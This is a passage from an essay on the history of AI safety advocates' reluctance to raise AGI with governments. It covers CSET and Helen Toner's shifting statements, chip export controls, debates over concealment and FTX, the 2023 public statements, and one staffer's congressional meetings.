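The nuclear case gives the race worry some support, because scientists who warned their government did help to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner. But their warning to Roosevelt included the claim that Germany might build a bomb first, and fear of Germany drew most of them into the project. A researcher in the 2010s could have told an official that AGI might be dangerous without claiming that China was close to building it. Belfield's examples are a strong argument against making that second claim without evidence, but a weak argument for silence, since better information would have helped in each of them. The formal race model leaves out false alarms about a rival, because every team in it really is racing.

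The nuclear precedent is still only one case, and the war makes it an unusual one. The American bomb programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending, so the government could take a gamble that would have been hard to defend in peacetime. Physicists also knew who the enemy was. In the 2010s the leading AI developers were mostly companies, and no government was looking for a weapon to end a war.

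The case also does little to settle the credibility worry. Szilárd could get Einstein to sign his letter, and by 1939 physicists in several countries had measured the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. People worried about AGI had no comparable measurement to show officials.

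## What the think tanks and funders published

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy and was meant to bring officials evidence about AI. It first studied skilled workers, computer chips and competition with China. When an interviewer asked about something like AGI, CSET's director of strategy said it wasn't part of the job. CSET may have been following the norm against raising AGI with governments, since its funder worried about transformative AI, or its staff may just have been studying something else.

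### How CSET chose its subject

In Wiblin and Harris's *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, said the founders had asked which technologies officials wanted to hear about and which would probably have big effects within a few years. They chose AI for the first couple of years, left biotechnology to a centre at Johns Hopkins that was already covering it well, and kept quantum computing as a possible later subject. Toner expected AI to stay relevant but said it might "do a bit of a blockchain" and fade, in which case CSET would move on.

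CSET also worked on competition with China because officials kept asking about it. In one early project, it studied where AI researchers trained and moved, and looked for changes to visa rules that agencies could make without a new law. Toner thought this kind of help was underrated, because the people with the power to decide had no time to work out the options.

Open Philanthropy said publicly that it funded work on nearer-term issues with transformative AI in mind, so it could care about AGI while most of the people it paid did not. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner said she came from the AI safety community but most of her team were not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything.

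Her interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had a theory that CSET existed only because of Jason Matheny, its first head. Schneider thought the funders had paid no attention to the security risks of China's AI growth until Matheny, whom they trusted, persuaded them. If so, they were taking on a new subject rather than disguising an old one. But Schneider had spent years trying to convince people that competition with China mattered, and he was guessing at the funders' thinking from outside.

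### Toner on AGI, 2019 to 2025

In the 2019 interview, Wiblin asked whether anybody in Washington or at CSET thought about machines that learn to reason in general and then act in unfamiliar areas as people do. Toner said it was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about at weekends. She said Washington had a healthy scepticism about the idea, and CSET's work was meant to help with near-term decisions.

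The plain explanation fits this answer best. Few audiences were friendlier to talk of AGI than 80,000 Hours listeners, so Toner had little reason to hide an interest in it from them, although officials could listen too. The worry about credibility may also have played a part, because the think tank was six months old and needed sceptical officials to trust it.

Much of what Toner said in public that summer would have discouraged a race. She had just testified to a commission that Congress set up to monitor the risks of dealing with China. She mainly argued that the United States couldn't lock AI inside its borders, because researchers published almost everything and the best would leave if the government tried to stop them. She liked to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a sentence to see whether it still made sense. She also compared AI to electricity, which made it strange to ask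 who would get it first.

Elsa Kania, a CSET colleague who studied the Chinese military, joined her in the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative* (2019). Kania objected to the phrase "arms race" because AI has so many uses, and asked whether people meant a race to build something like AGI or a contest to use AI well across a whole economy. Both were more worried about what China was already doing with AI, especially its surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

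Someone who secretly feared starting a race for AGI would have said much the same things, so readers can't tell from these interviews whether the speakers had that fear or sincerely believed what they said. Others could check Toner's reasons, which concerned the AI of 2019. She thought it was far too brittle for a battlefield. Still, comparing AI to electricity is reassuring. Wiblin said the comparison made him more doubtful that anyone could do much to change AI's long-term effects. An official who accepted it would have had little reason to ask what might happen if one country reached AGI first.

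On 17 September 2024 Toner gave a Senate subcommittee a very different message. In the *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that the biggest disconnect between insiders and the public concerned the handful of companies trying to build AGI, which she defined as AI roughly as smart as a human. She named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. She wrote that people in policy often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, but that the companies' scientists and engineers were serious about it. Many of them thought it was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She also wrote that many company heads and experts thought people might be unable to control AI smarter than themselves. She quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

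This was easier to say than it would have been in 2019. Toner could report what the companies believed without predicting AGI herself, which removed much of the worry about credibility. She had also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023, so it was hard for senators to dismiss her as a crank.

She also knew what to ask for, so the readiness worry no longer applied. Her list included:

- rules that make developers of high-stakes systems disclose their testing and their accidents
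- outside audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- clearer liability for harm
- public money for research on measuring AI and making it safe

Toner argued that these measures would also help with existing AI, so a senator who thought AGI was nonsense could still support them. In a closing note, she argued that China was far from being able to overtake the United States and that fear of China was a weak reason not to regulate.

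An article in TIME quoted the line about the disconnect from Toner's testimony and called AGI "an impending reality", though Toner had called human-level AI within a decade or two "a real possibility".

In 2025 Toner became CSET's interim executive director. She told ChinaTalk that AGI was a messy and contested concept and that she preferred to talk about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems of the day. She said that for years there had been a large gap between the systems researchers could test and the ones people feared. The gap had narrowed over the previous two years, so researchers could now study current systems and extrapolate, which suited CSET's methods. She was hiring somebody to do this. She also said that CSET would not predict AGI in 2027, but that it should consider the possibility of AGI arriving soon enough to matter for policy.

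In another interview that year, with 80,000 Hours, she said that the belief that someone could soon build AGI, and that this would be very bad, was still "relatively insular". She thought that neither the American nor the Chinese government was AGI-pilled, and that Washington might have good reasons not to be. She also doubted that the race between the two countries had a finish line. Being first would be decisive if one company's AI could start improving itself and pull ahead, but if AI spread gradually through many uses, the two countries would keep competing.

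Toner had already told the Senate about AGI, so the discretion norm doesn't explain this reserve. She seems to have been unsure what the term meant, and she was now speaking for an organisation whose staff mostly didn't share the safety community's outlook.

### Words that stood in for AGI

MIRI's chief executive used blunter language than Open Philanthropy and CSET usually did. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) told a Senate forum on AI that humanity faced challenges in safely reaching a world with "smarter-than-human" AI.

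| Phrase | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Open Philanthropy's grantmaking | Any AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it is general |
| Emerging technology | CSET's name | AI, chips and biotechnology, with room for others |
| Advanced AI | Toner's 2024 testimony | The powerful systems that companies are building on the way to AGI, and perhaps AGI too |
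| Frontier AI | Toner in 2025 | The most capable systems of the day |
| Smarter-than-human AI | Bourgon's 2023 statement | AI that surpasses people |

These phrases could partly substitute for "AGI", because each let a speaker discuss the systems that might lead to it. A legislator can also require companies to report on advanced AI without first deciding whether AGI is possible. In her testimony, Toner mostly used "AGI" for the companies' goal and "advanced AI" for the systems she wanted Congress to write reporting rules for. A speaker who uses both terms in one document isn't hiding AGI, but "advanced AI" on its own can mislead, because an official who hears it may imagine a slightly better chatbot.

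Even "emerging technology" was a novelty at first. Toner told ChinaTalk that when CSET's founders proposed an organisation on emerging technology and national security, people asked whether it would have about four staff. A funder trying to avoid notice could have chosen a more familiar phrase.

These examples can't show how often anyone chose the milder word. That would take a count of terms across reports from CSET and from similar think tanks that Open Philanthropy did not fund. Even a count could mislead. Toner pointed out in 2025 that the same Chinese phrase means both AGI and "general-purpose AI", the more ordinary kind that can do many jobs, so counting that phrase in Chinese plans would mix two very different ambitions.

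Speakers could also replace the argument, not only the word. Wiblin admitted to Toner in 2019 that when people asked why he cared about AI policy, he would say that AI might become extremely good at hacking, then wonder whether that was true. He also admitted that he kept comparing AI to nuclear weapons and an arms race because the comparison was easy to explain. Toner thought he was probably right about hacking. But he was telling listeners about a danger he was unsure of, and using the comparison that people worried about a race most wanted to avoid.

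By 2025 some people wanted to drop the word AGI for reasons other than discretion. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, promoted The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary that praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI plan. It objected that the term has no clear definition and matters mainly to people in the industry. It also argued that talk of imminent AGI makes anxious students and teachers hurry to adopt AI tools, which brings AI companies more users, data and revenue. It said officials should think about how to use AI, guided by evidence.

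In her testimony, Toner had started from the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. She agreed that experts can't settle what counts as AGI and that arguments about the definition often derail policy discussions. But companies were spending billions of dollars to build machines that could do more and more of what only people had been able to do, and she thought officials needed to know about it whatever anyone called the result. Her argument is stronger, since a government can prepare for what a company is trying to build before anyone can define it exactly. The commentary also shows that by 2025 a policy paper's omission of AGI wasn't necessarily a sign of the discretion norm, since its writer might simply have thought the word was hype.

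### Export controls

CSET's best-known influence was on the American controls on China's access to chips and the machines that make them. In 2019 its researchers studied what AI progress depends on, including skilled people, data and computing power. On computing power, they concentrated on the chipmaking machines.

Toner explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Refusing to sell something is useful only if the buyer can't get it elsewhere. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, and American companies make most chip-design software. Without those machines and that software, China would struggle to build its own chip industry and would have to keep depending on American chips.

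This is consistent with Toner's 2019 warning against trying to lock up AI research. She had said that restrictions make sense if the technology can be contained and researchers agree that it should be. A machine that fills several aircraft is easier to contain than a published algorithm, which anyone can copy.

The public case for controlling chips changed over time. Toner recalled that it first rested on China's military and its human rights abuses. Observers soon noticed that this didn't fit, because a drone carries a small chip, and software that recognises faces or voices doesn't need an enormous data centre. The next argument was that the controls would stop China from building very advanced AI. Toner thought this made the most sense, because such AI does need huge numbers of the best chips. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was defining victory over China as a larger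 share of the chip market, so selling chips to China counted as winning.

The race worry could explain the first version, since announcing that chips mattered because of AGI would have advertised AGI to Beijing. Toner's explanation is more ordinary and more convincing. AI is a complicated technology with many uses, and hostility to China was one of the few things American politicians agreed on, so they could support a measure because it hurt China without agreeing on its purpose. Many surely cared about the Chinese army and Xinjiang. But because nobody had stated the aim clearly, Sacks could easily replace it.

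On 8 March 2023, Matheny, then running RAND, gave senators something between the first two versions. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023), the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, asked why bans on exports to China might be appropriate. Matheny answered that AI can speed up the development of other technologies. His early example was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, which is useful for medicine but could also help someone design a pathogen. He then discussed cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance in Xinjiang. His first point was a weaker form of Shulman and Armstrong's argument about an intelligence explosion. He described AI speeding up research but did not mention an explosion, so senators would have had to infer that possibility themselves.

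CSET's work became part of the rivalry with China even though it left out AGI. Wiblin suggested in 2025 that cutting off China's access to the machines was a fairly hostile act. Toner replied that Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would take such steps, and that American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei had confirmed it. She thought the controls on machines had probably made little difference to relations, and that the effect of the chip controls was more debatable. If she is right, the controls did not start a race, but avoiding the term AGI had little to do with that.

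### A senator's question

At the March 2023 hearing, Matheny recommended eight actions, none of which mentioned AGI. Most concerned conventional security, such as better intelligence on foreign AI developers and more spending on defences against engineered diseases. Others would also appeal to somebody worried about AGI. He suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for, and that its contracts require measures to stop AI systems from misbehaving by accident. He also urged caution about releasing powerful language models for anyone to use.

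The dispute about Matheny concerns a different exchange, which Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a written dialogue from 2023. In his account, a senator brought up apocalyptic risks from AI and asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny just said "I don't know". Habryka sympathized with people who found the subject too strange to explain from scratch, but in this case the senator had already raised it. He thought the answer looked like an attempt to obscure what Matheny believed.

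Habryka didn't say which hearing he meant, and Matheny testified at more than one that year. *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, an account of a later hearing, reports that Senator Mike Rounds said pausing AI development was riskier than continuing because competitors would leap ahead. Without the full exchange, it is hard to know what else Matheny said or what tone he took.

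The answer may simply have been true, since nobody knows how likely an AI apocalypse is. In her testimony the next year, Toner similarly admitted that she did not know how long the world had to prepare or how hard such AI would be to control, but she had already told senators why they should worry. An expert who says only "I don't know" may leave the impression that the risk is not worth thinking about. The answer could also have included Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate for transformative AI, though that is a forecast of powerful AI, not of disaster.

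If Matheny was holding something back, the credibility worry explains it best. RAND runs research centres for the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, so its president has a lot of credibility to lose. The race worry doesn't fit, because the senator had already raised the subject. The readiness worry doesn't fit either, because Matheny had shown in March that he knew what to ask for. But a three-word answer that one critic remembered is weak evidence of what Matheny believed.

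### Friendships and funding

Habryka's partner in the dialogue had worked at the AI company Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington. Conjecture had recently accused many people in AI safety of lying about their beliefs, which prompted the conversation. The former employee used to agree with that complaint but had become more sympathetic to people who dealt with the government. This person had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned the risk of human extinction, and several congressional aides had told the former employee that the subject would be badly received.

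In meetings, AI safety researchers were often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then talk about real dangers that were easier to grasp, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They worried that this misled people even when every statement was accurate. A speaker who says that AI has "immense potential, but also immense risks" doesn't sound like somebody who thinks everyone might die, and officials judge how serious a danger is partly from the speaker's tone.

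They disliked asking people to stay away from journalists for fear of looking foolish, but leaned towards approving of silence meant to stop governments from speeding up AI. Habryka said that over the previous five years or so, people working on AI governance had usually been the loudest in urging others to talk less about extinction, because they were afraid of looking like clowns.

The former employee also said that a few people in AI governance outside Washington planned to play down their friendship with the former employee if anyone asked how they knew each other, and wanted the former employee to do the same. Habryka had heard from a number of effective altruists in Washington that people there recruited others from the movement into important policy jobs, asked them to keep quiet about how close they were, and punished those who talked.

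These two accounts are partly second-hand, and both people already thought the field was too secretive. They still agreed that some stigma was unfair and that concealment is sometimes right. Habryka's examples were dissidents under a dictatorship and gay people in a hostile society. He thought effective altruists lost any such excuse in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and its collapse exposed an enormous fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors. He had also lobbied heavily in Washington, and Habryka couldn't distinguish his methods from those of other effective altruists. Habryka feared that if people found out about the hidden connections for themselves, their trust would be very hard to win back.

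Journalists found out about some of these connections. In 2023 Politico published two articles that, in Habryka's summary, tried to show that effective altruists had formed a conspiracy in Washington with a lot of unaccountable power. Habryka was fairly pleased with the articles. He suggested that somebody write to the reporter, admit to being "a bit conspiratorial", and explain that the people involved feared a catastrophe and were not trying to profit from AI. The former Conjecture employee was also glad the articles had come out, but wished that people had disclosed the connections first. The former employee thought the publicity had so far done very little to block anyone's work, which suggests that people had overestimated the harm of being open. They also objected that journalists tended to mention FTX without adding that effective altruists had thought harder than most about catastrophic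 risks from AI.

Much of the funding was already public. Open Philanthropy published its grants to CSET, and both of Toner's 2019 interviews introduced her as a former Open Philanthropy employee. Wiblin also told listeners that CSET's biggest donor supported 80,000 Hours. Outsiders had a harder time finding out who was friends with whom, and how worried they were.

The silence about friendships is the hardest of these to excuse. Someone who studies chip factories has an obvious reason not to mention AGI, but no such reason to hide a friendship. Hiding one doesn't help prevent a race either, and it has nothing to do with whether anyone has a good policy to propose. The remaining explanation is the worry about credibility, here a fear that officials would think less of anyone linked to effective altruism.

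Habryka considered writing a post that would name the people and organisations involved in AI policy in Washington and explain their past plans. He had promised to keep too many secrets to write it freely, and he expected it to make him a lot of enemies. The former Conjecture employee was afraid of that too, and also worried that the post would make good plans harder to carry out. They agreed to ask around first.

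## Why people changed their minds after ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested preparing governments for an AGI "warning shot", an incident that frightens officials into acting before anyone builds a hostile AGI. The member had been "slightly against talking to governments about AGI" before ChatGPT, because interested officials might invest in the technology and bring it closer. But ChatGPT had started a race anyway, the member wrote, so talking to governments now seemed one of the best options left.

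Under the decision rule described earlier, someone should start speaking up once governments seem likely to notice AGI without help, and the author did. But this reasoning has a gap, because the author had feared that governments would put money into AGI, and in the spring of 2023 that could still happen. *Timeline of AI safety* lists only companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google) as competitors in the race that ChatGPT started.

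Eliezer Yudkowsky had just called for a worldwide shutdown of the largest AI training runs, and the author saw no chance of governments agreeing to that immediately. But the author thought that officials who had already heard of the idea might accept it after an accident and act within weeks instead of years. One reader objected that only well-meaning developers would obey such rules, which would give the others an advantage. The author answered that the plan was for an emergency.

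In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, described a similar change of mind. He had once thought that openness about progress towards AGI would make rivals race harder, but he had come to think that they would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. He was discussing whether AI companies should reveal their progress, the kind of detailed knowledge that is dangerous according to the original race model. Someone who no longer worries that revealing such details would speed up the race has little reason to worry that simply saying AGI matters would do so.

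### Changes that began before ChatGPT

ChatGPT can't explain every change of mind, because some people had changed theirs before it came out. Jeffrey Ladish was one of the three people who complained that biosecurity researchers called things information hazards too readily. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 to do research that could help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control.

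Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave a more specific account in the discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. He had long thought that Google would see AI as a threat to its search engine once language models scored well enough on a broad knowledge test called MMLU, and he expected that to happen in 2023. At a party before ChatGPT's release, he noticed that well-connected people were becoming much more anxious about AI. He expected interest to grow sharply, so during 2022 he cut back his technical research and wrote for experts and the public instead. He also held back one finished paper for months, until OpenAI released GPT-4, because he thought the timing would be better.

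Neither man said he had previously believed in keeping quiet. Their accounts help to show when the field turned towards officials and the public, but they don't explain why anyone gave up the norm of discretion.

Katja Grace, who had interviewed Wellerstein about nuclear secrecy for MIRI, wrote more directly about the norm. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she described a "quasi-taboo" on the idea of deliberately slowing AI progress. She published it on 22 December, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, but she had been arguing with people about the subject for many months and thought they were moving towards her view. The objections she had heard included that slowing AI in America would let less careful countries win, that nobody could coordinate the whole world, and that regulators were too ignorant to help. Some people also thought it would betray friends at AI companies,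 whose goodwill the field needed.

Grace thought these standards were inconsistent, since people who had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed an international agreement as too ambitious.

The taboo Grace described was against proposing to slow AI down, so someone could have respected it and still told officials about AGI. In practice the two subjects were hard to separate, because an alarmed official would probably ask whether to slow AI down. Grace also warned that she saw only one part of the field and that people in Washington might think differently.

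### The public statements of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, led the effort, and the signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Albergotti 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*).

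Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, explained in an interview why it had switched from calling for debate to calling for an immediate pause. According to the summary *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had left fewer people arguing that AGI was impossible or centuries away. Tallinn said that people all over the world were asking why a small group in Silicon Valley could take such risks with everyone's future.

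Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. On 29 March, jacquesthibs (2023) posted excerpts from his reply in TIME under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky argued that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would not be enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for militaries, and governments willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement.

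Yudkowsky had thought governments very unlikely to adopt anything like this. Friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were more receptive than he assumed, and that many who were hearing about AGI for the first time said perhaps nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him a little hope. A podcast interview in February had also gone better than he expected. In TIME's profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he compared his earlier efforts to addressing the void and said that "people listened instead. So I doubled down on that."

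On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures.

The people behind these statements had already spoken publicly about AI. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter in 2015, and Yudkowsky had been writing about AI for two decades. They were now addressing a wider audience and asking for much more. The statements may have done more to change other people's minds, because a researcher who had worried about sounding like a crank could now point to the signatures of three chief executives.

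MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had thought a technical solution was more likely than an international agreement to stop dangerous AI. MIRI (2024) gave two reasons for reversing that judgement and changing its strategy. Its staff had become even less hopeful that anyone would learn to make such AI safe in time, and the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction more reasonably than the staff had expected.

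### Five explanations

At least five things could have led people to speak up, and they would have done so at different times.

| Explanation | Worry it would ease | When people should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT let the secret out | Race | Suddenly, from December 2022 |
| The subject became respectable | Credibility | In a wave, as well-known people spoke out during 2023 |
| People expected AGI sooner | None directly | After each surprising model, including some before ChatGPT |
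| Somebody had concrete requests | Readiness | Gradually, as lists of policies appeared |
| The FTX collapse weakened deference to cautious leaders | None directly | From mid-November 2022, mostly among effective altruists |

The warning-shots author fits the first explanation exactly. Siméon Campos provides better evidence for it than any later recollection could, because in December 2022 he advised avoiding publicity only while governments knew little about AGI. He had therefore written down what would change his mind before he knew how governments would react.

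More of the dated evidence from 2023 fits the explanation that AGI had become a respectable subject. MIRI thought the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, had been pivotal in shifting the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in politics and still be taken seriously. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI, joked that the window was moving so fast that it was "breaking the sound barrier". In a YouGov poll that August, 76% of American adults said they worried that machine intelligence could cause human extinction. People such as Akash Wasil, who raised the subject with congressional offices that year, could do so with much less embarrassment.

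AGI became a respectable subject largely because the models had improved. Hinton and Bengio became more worried about AI's dangers after they began to take AGI more seriously. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a safety researcher credited OpenAI with releasing products that were useful and fallible enough for society to discuss AI concretely. On this view, the companies' products started a discussion that two decades of careful essays had failed to start.

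Shorter timelines are harder to assess, because they could push people either way. Campos had counted an early AGI as a reason for silence, but MIRI took it as a reason to speak. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, though one said 52. If nobody could solve the technical problem that quickly, governments were the main hope left, however slow they were. So expecting AGI soon explains a change of mind only in someone who had also given up on the alternatives.

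The dates count against the explanation that people changed their minds because they had concrete requests to make. Most of the lists of requests came after the attention that was supposed to depend on them. Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas for American policy in April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, although he thought that the United States generally over-regulates. By July there was a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, but its compiler still thought people were neglecting international agreements. One researcher at an AI company wrote that he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready if he had expected attention to arrive so suddenly. He had assumed that the field's requests would grow gradually as it convinced more people.

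Another commenter had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because they knew of no policies that seemed to help. They had also accepted Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that there would be "no fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable to act. They later decided this was wrong, because developments in AI had alarmed many people. They attributed their change of mind mostly to these events and hardly at all to new policy ideas.

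### The dispute over FTX

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Oliver Habryka suggested that people had grown fed up, mostly after FTX failed, with a vague, cautious consensus among effective altruists. They began to ignore it and speak publicly, and he thought their statements were what had moved policy. He gave the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article and the extinction statement as examples.

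Habryka called this one of his explanations and offered another, in which everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and people would have laughed at anyone who raised the subject earlier. He doubted the second explanation because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had attracted the interest of Bill Gates and Elon Musk by 2015. The other participant in the dialogue wasn't convinced that people could have warned loudly of extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared.

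One commenter had the impression that the change had "basically 0 to do with FTX". In their view, people became bolder because everybody could see ChatGPT and they expected their worries to be taken seriously. Yudkowsky had also decided to do more after a podcast appearance went well. A second commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had been growing more openly pessimistic since MIRI published a series of conversations in late 2021, when FTX was still flourishing. Somebody defending Habryka's explanation replied that it was meant to cover the TIME article, not the earlier essays. The second commenter thought those essays led roughly towards the TIME article regardless of FTX.

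The timing doesn't show whether ChatGPT or the collapse of FTX changed people's minds, since FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. Looking at who changed helps more. If the collapse had led people to stop deferring to cautious leaders, the change should have been strongest among effective altruists who had deferred to them. But Hinton, Bengio and Musk had not been taking instructions from those leaders. Hendrycks had changed course earlier in 2022. Tallinn cited ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain the pause letter.

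The FTX scandal may also have made it harder to approach governments. One contributor to the discussion of why the field was unprepared thought it had seriously damaged the standing of the field's most powerful advocates among insiders, though enough credibility remained to work with. The scandal probably led some effective altruists to speak more openly, as it did Habryka, but it doesn't explain the public statements well.

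### What the recollections are worth

People who said in April 2023 that they had opposed briefing governments in 2021 were recalling an old opinion after events had made it look mistaken. They may have remembered their opposition as weaker than it was, and so described themselves as "slightly against". They may also have dated the change to ChatGPT because it was memorable, even if they had been wavering for a year, as Grace's friends apparently were. One reader of the discussion about unpreparedness complained of "massive hindsight bias", arguing that the field had ended up in one of many possible worlds and could have prepared for the wrong one.

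The people who described their change publicly were also unrepresentative of the field. Forum users who had changed their minds had more reason to post than those who still favoured silence. People who worked in government, or advised it, often couldn't discuss what they had told officials. A handful of posts is therefore not enough to sensibly estimate what share of researchers changed their minds.

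Few of the people who had set the earlier tone described changing their minds. Carrick Flynn marked his essay as no longer endorsed without explaining why. Muehlhauser came closest, but he had changed his mind about which policies to request, rather than decided that not raising AGI had been a mistake. The warning-shots author remarked that they were "not a diplomat" and hoped that someone better qualified would take over. These accounts show that ordinary members of the community found the reversal natural, but they show much less about what the funders and think tanks were thinking.

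### Those who stayed wary

Some people thought the publicity had gone too well. In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the year's efforts "may have been too successful too soon". The contributor thought AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. They expected that by 2028 the public would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing like extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look silly just as the danger was becoming serious, and would be harder to persuade a second time.

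This is the same worry about credibility, applied to everyone who had believed the speaker rather than to the speaker. The contributor wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, rather than stay silent, and to avoid quarrels with researchers who studied AI's existing harms and might look right in five years.

One reader replied that even if the danger were twenty or thirty years off, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would accuse the advocates of raising a false alarm. The contributor called that a strong counter-argument. Another disagreed, arguing that years of useful and apparently harmless AI would make people less willing to believe in the risks. AI has since improved so quickly that the long timelines behind the worry look much less likely.

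People still worried about an AI race, and usually expressed this as advice about what to say. In early 2023, a prominent writer on AI's long-term importance explained how a warning could go wrong. If you tell a friend that AI could be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous, the friend may grasp only the first point, which is easier to understand, and rush to make sure the right country builds AI first. The writer had seen this happen in several important cases, and was especially worried about people in national security, who tend to think about staying ahead of other countries.

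The writer considered giving up on spreading the message but decided that advocates should explain how an AI might turn on its makers, because that gives a government a reason not to rush to build one. A vague warning that AI is dangerous doesn't give that reason, since "dangerous" also suggests "powerful". Bakerlee and Alexanian had worried about sharing specific details in biology, but specific details made the warning about AI safer.

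Another contributor, looking back on the first months after ChatGPT, thought visible progress had strengthened both the fear of an AI disaster and the fear of falling behind. Most of what governments had done so far, such as export controls, reflected the fear of falling behind. This is a serious objection to the warning-shots argument, because a government can notice AGI by itself and still draw the wrong conclusion from an outsider's briefing.

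Others agreed that AGI was now a public subject but doubted that public campaigning was the best use of the attention. Late in 2023 one writer argued that substantial regulation would probably come whatever the movement did, because language models seemed to have prompted more of the recent interest than effective altruists' advocacy had. The writer thought effective altruists would do better to work on making the rules sensible. Lisa, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed with the institute's new strategy in a footnote. She thought MIRI should concentrate on technical arguments for regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies, and she expected more from those companies over the next one to three years than from regulation.

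The disagreement about going public has continued. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the movement had worked mostly behind the scenes, and that some activists now wanted to copy the climate movement while others objected. The article came out after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. The activist groups Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

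After ChatGPT, a few people still hoped that governments might not look too closely at AI. In a discussion called *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, one commenter argued that governments "could still pay less attention", because officials have many other concerns and might not focus on AI if advocates avoided pointing to it too often. Another replied that governments were already working out the most powerful ways to use AI and had plenty of published material to work from. This person thought a badly designed pause might speed AI up, but expected the campaigning itself to have little effect compared with ChatGPT.

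## What happened when they began briefing governments

In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, who worked at the Center for AI Safety and had almost no policy experience, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff about the dangers of AI. He later described them under the name Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, one of the fullest accounts of how officials reacted to the subject.

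### Sixty meetings in Washington

Before he met with congressional staff, Wasil asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staff. Most thought such meetings were important and neglected, several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

He got meetings easily by sending a short email to staff who worked on technology policy, many of whom answered. Most were legislative assistants and correspondents, who hold mid-level or junior positions in an office. He told them that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI and described his ideas for licensing the most powerful systems. They asked about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate AI without losing to China.

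Wasil had not known whether staff would laugh at extinction as science fiction. Few had firm opinions, many were grateful that someone would explain what a language model was, and some said they were already worried about AI like Skynet from the *Terminator* films. These reactions are good evidence against the credibility worry, at least in mid-2023. Wasil pointed out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him that he had wasted their time. But some also sent him drafts their offices were working on or introduced him to colleagues, which politeness did not require. He met two members of Congress this way.

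Staff who were concerned about extinction rarely went on to work on it. Many were glad that somebody else was thinking about it and had no plans to do so themselves. About one office in ten wanted to lead on AI legislation or help write it. Wasil counted roughly four people who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to advance a bill, and he thought finding them was most of the trip's value.

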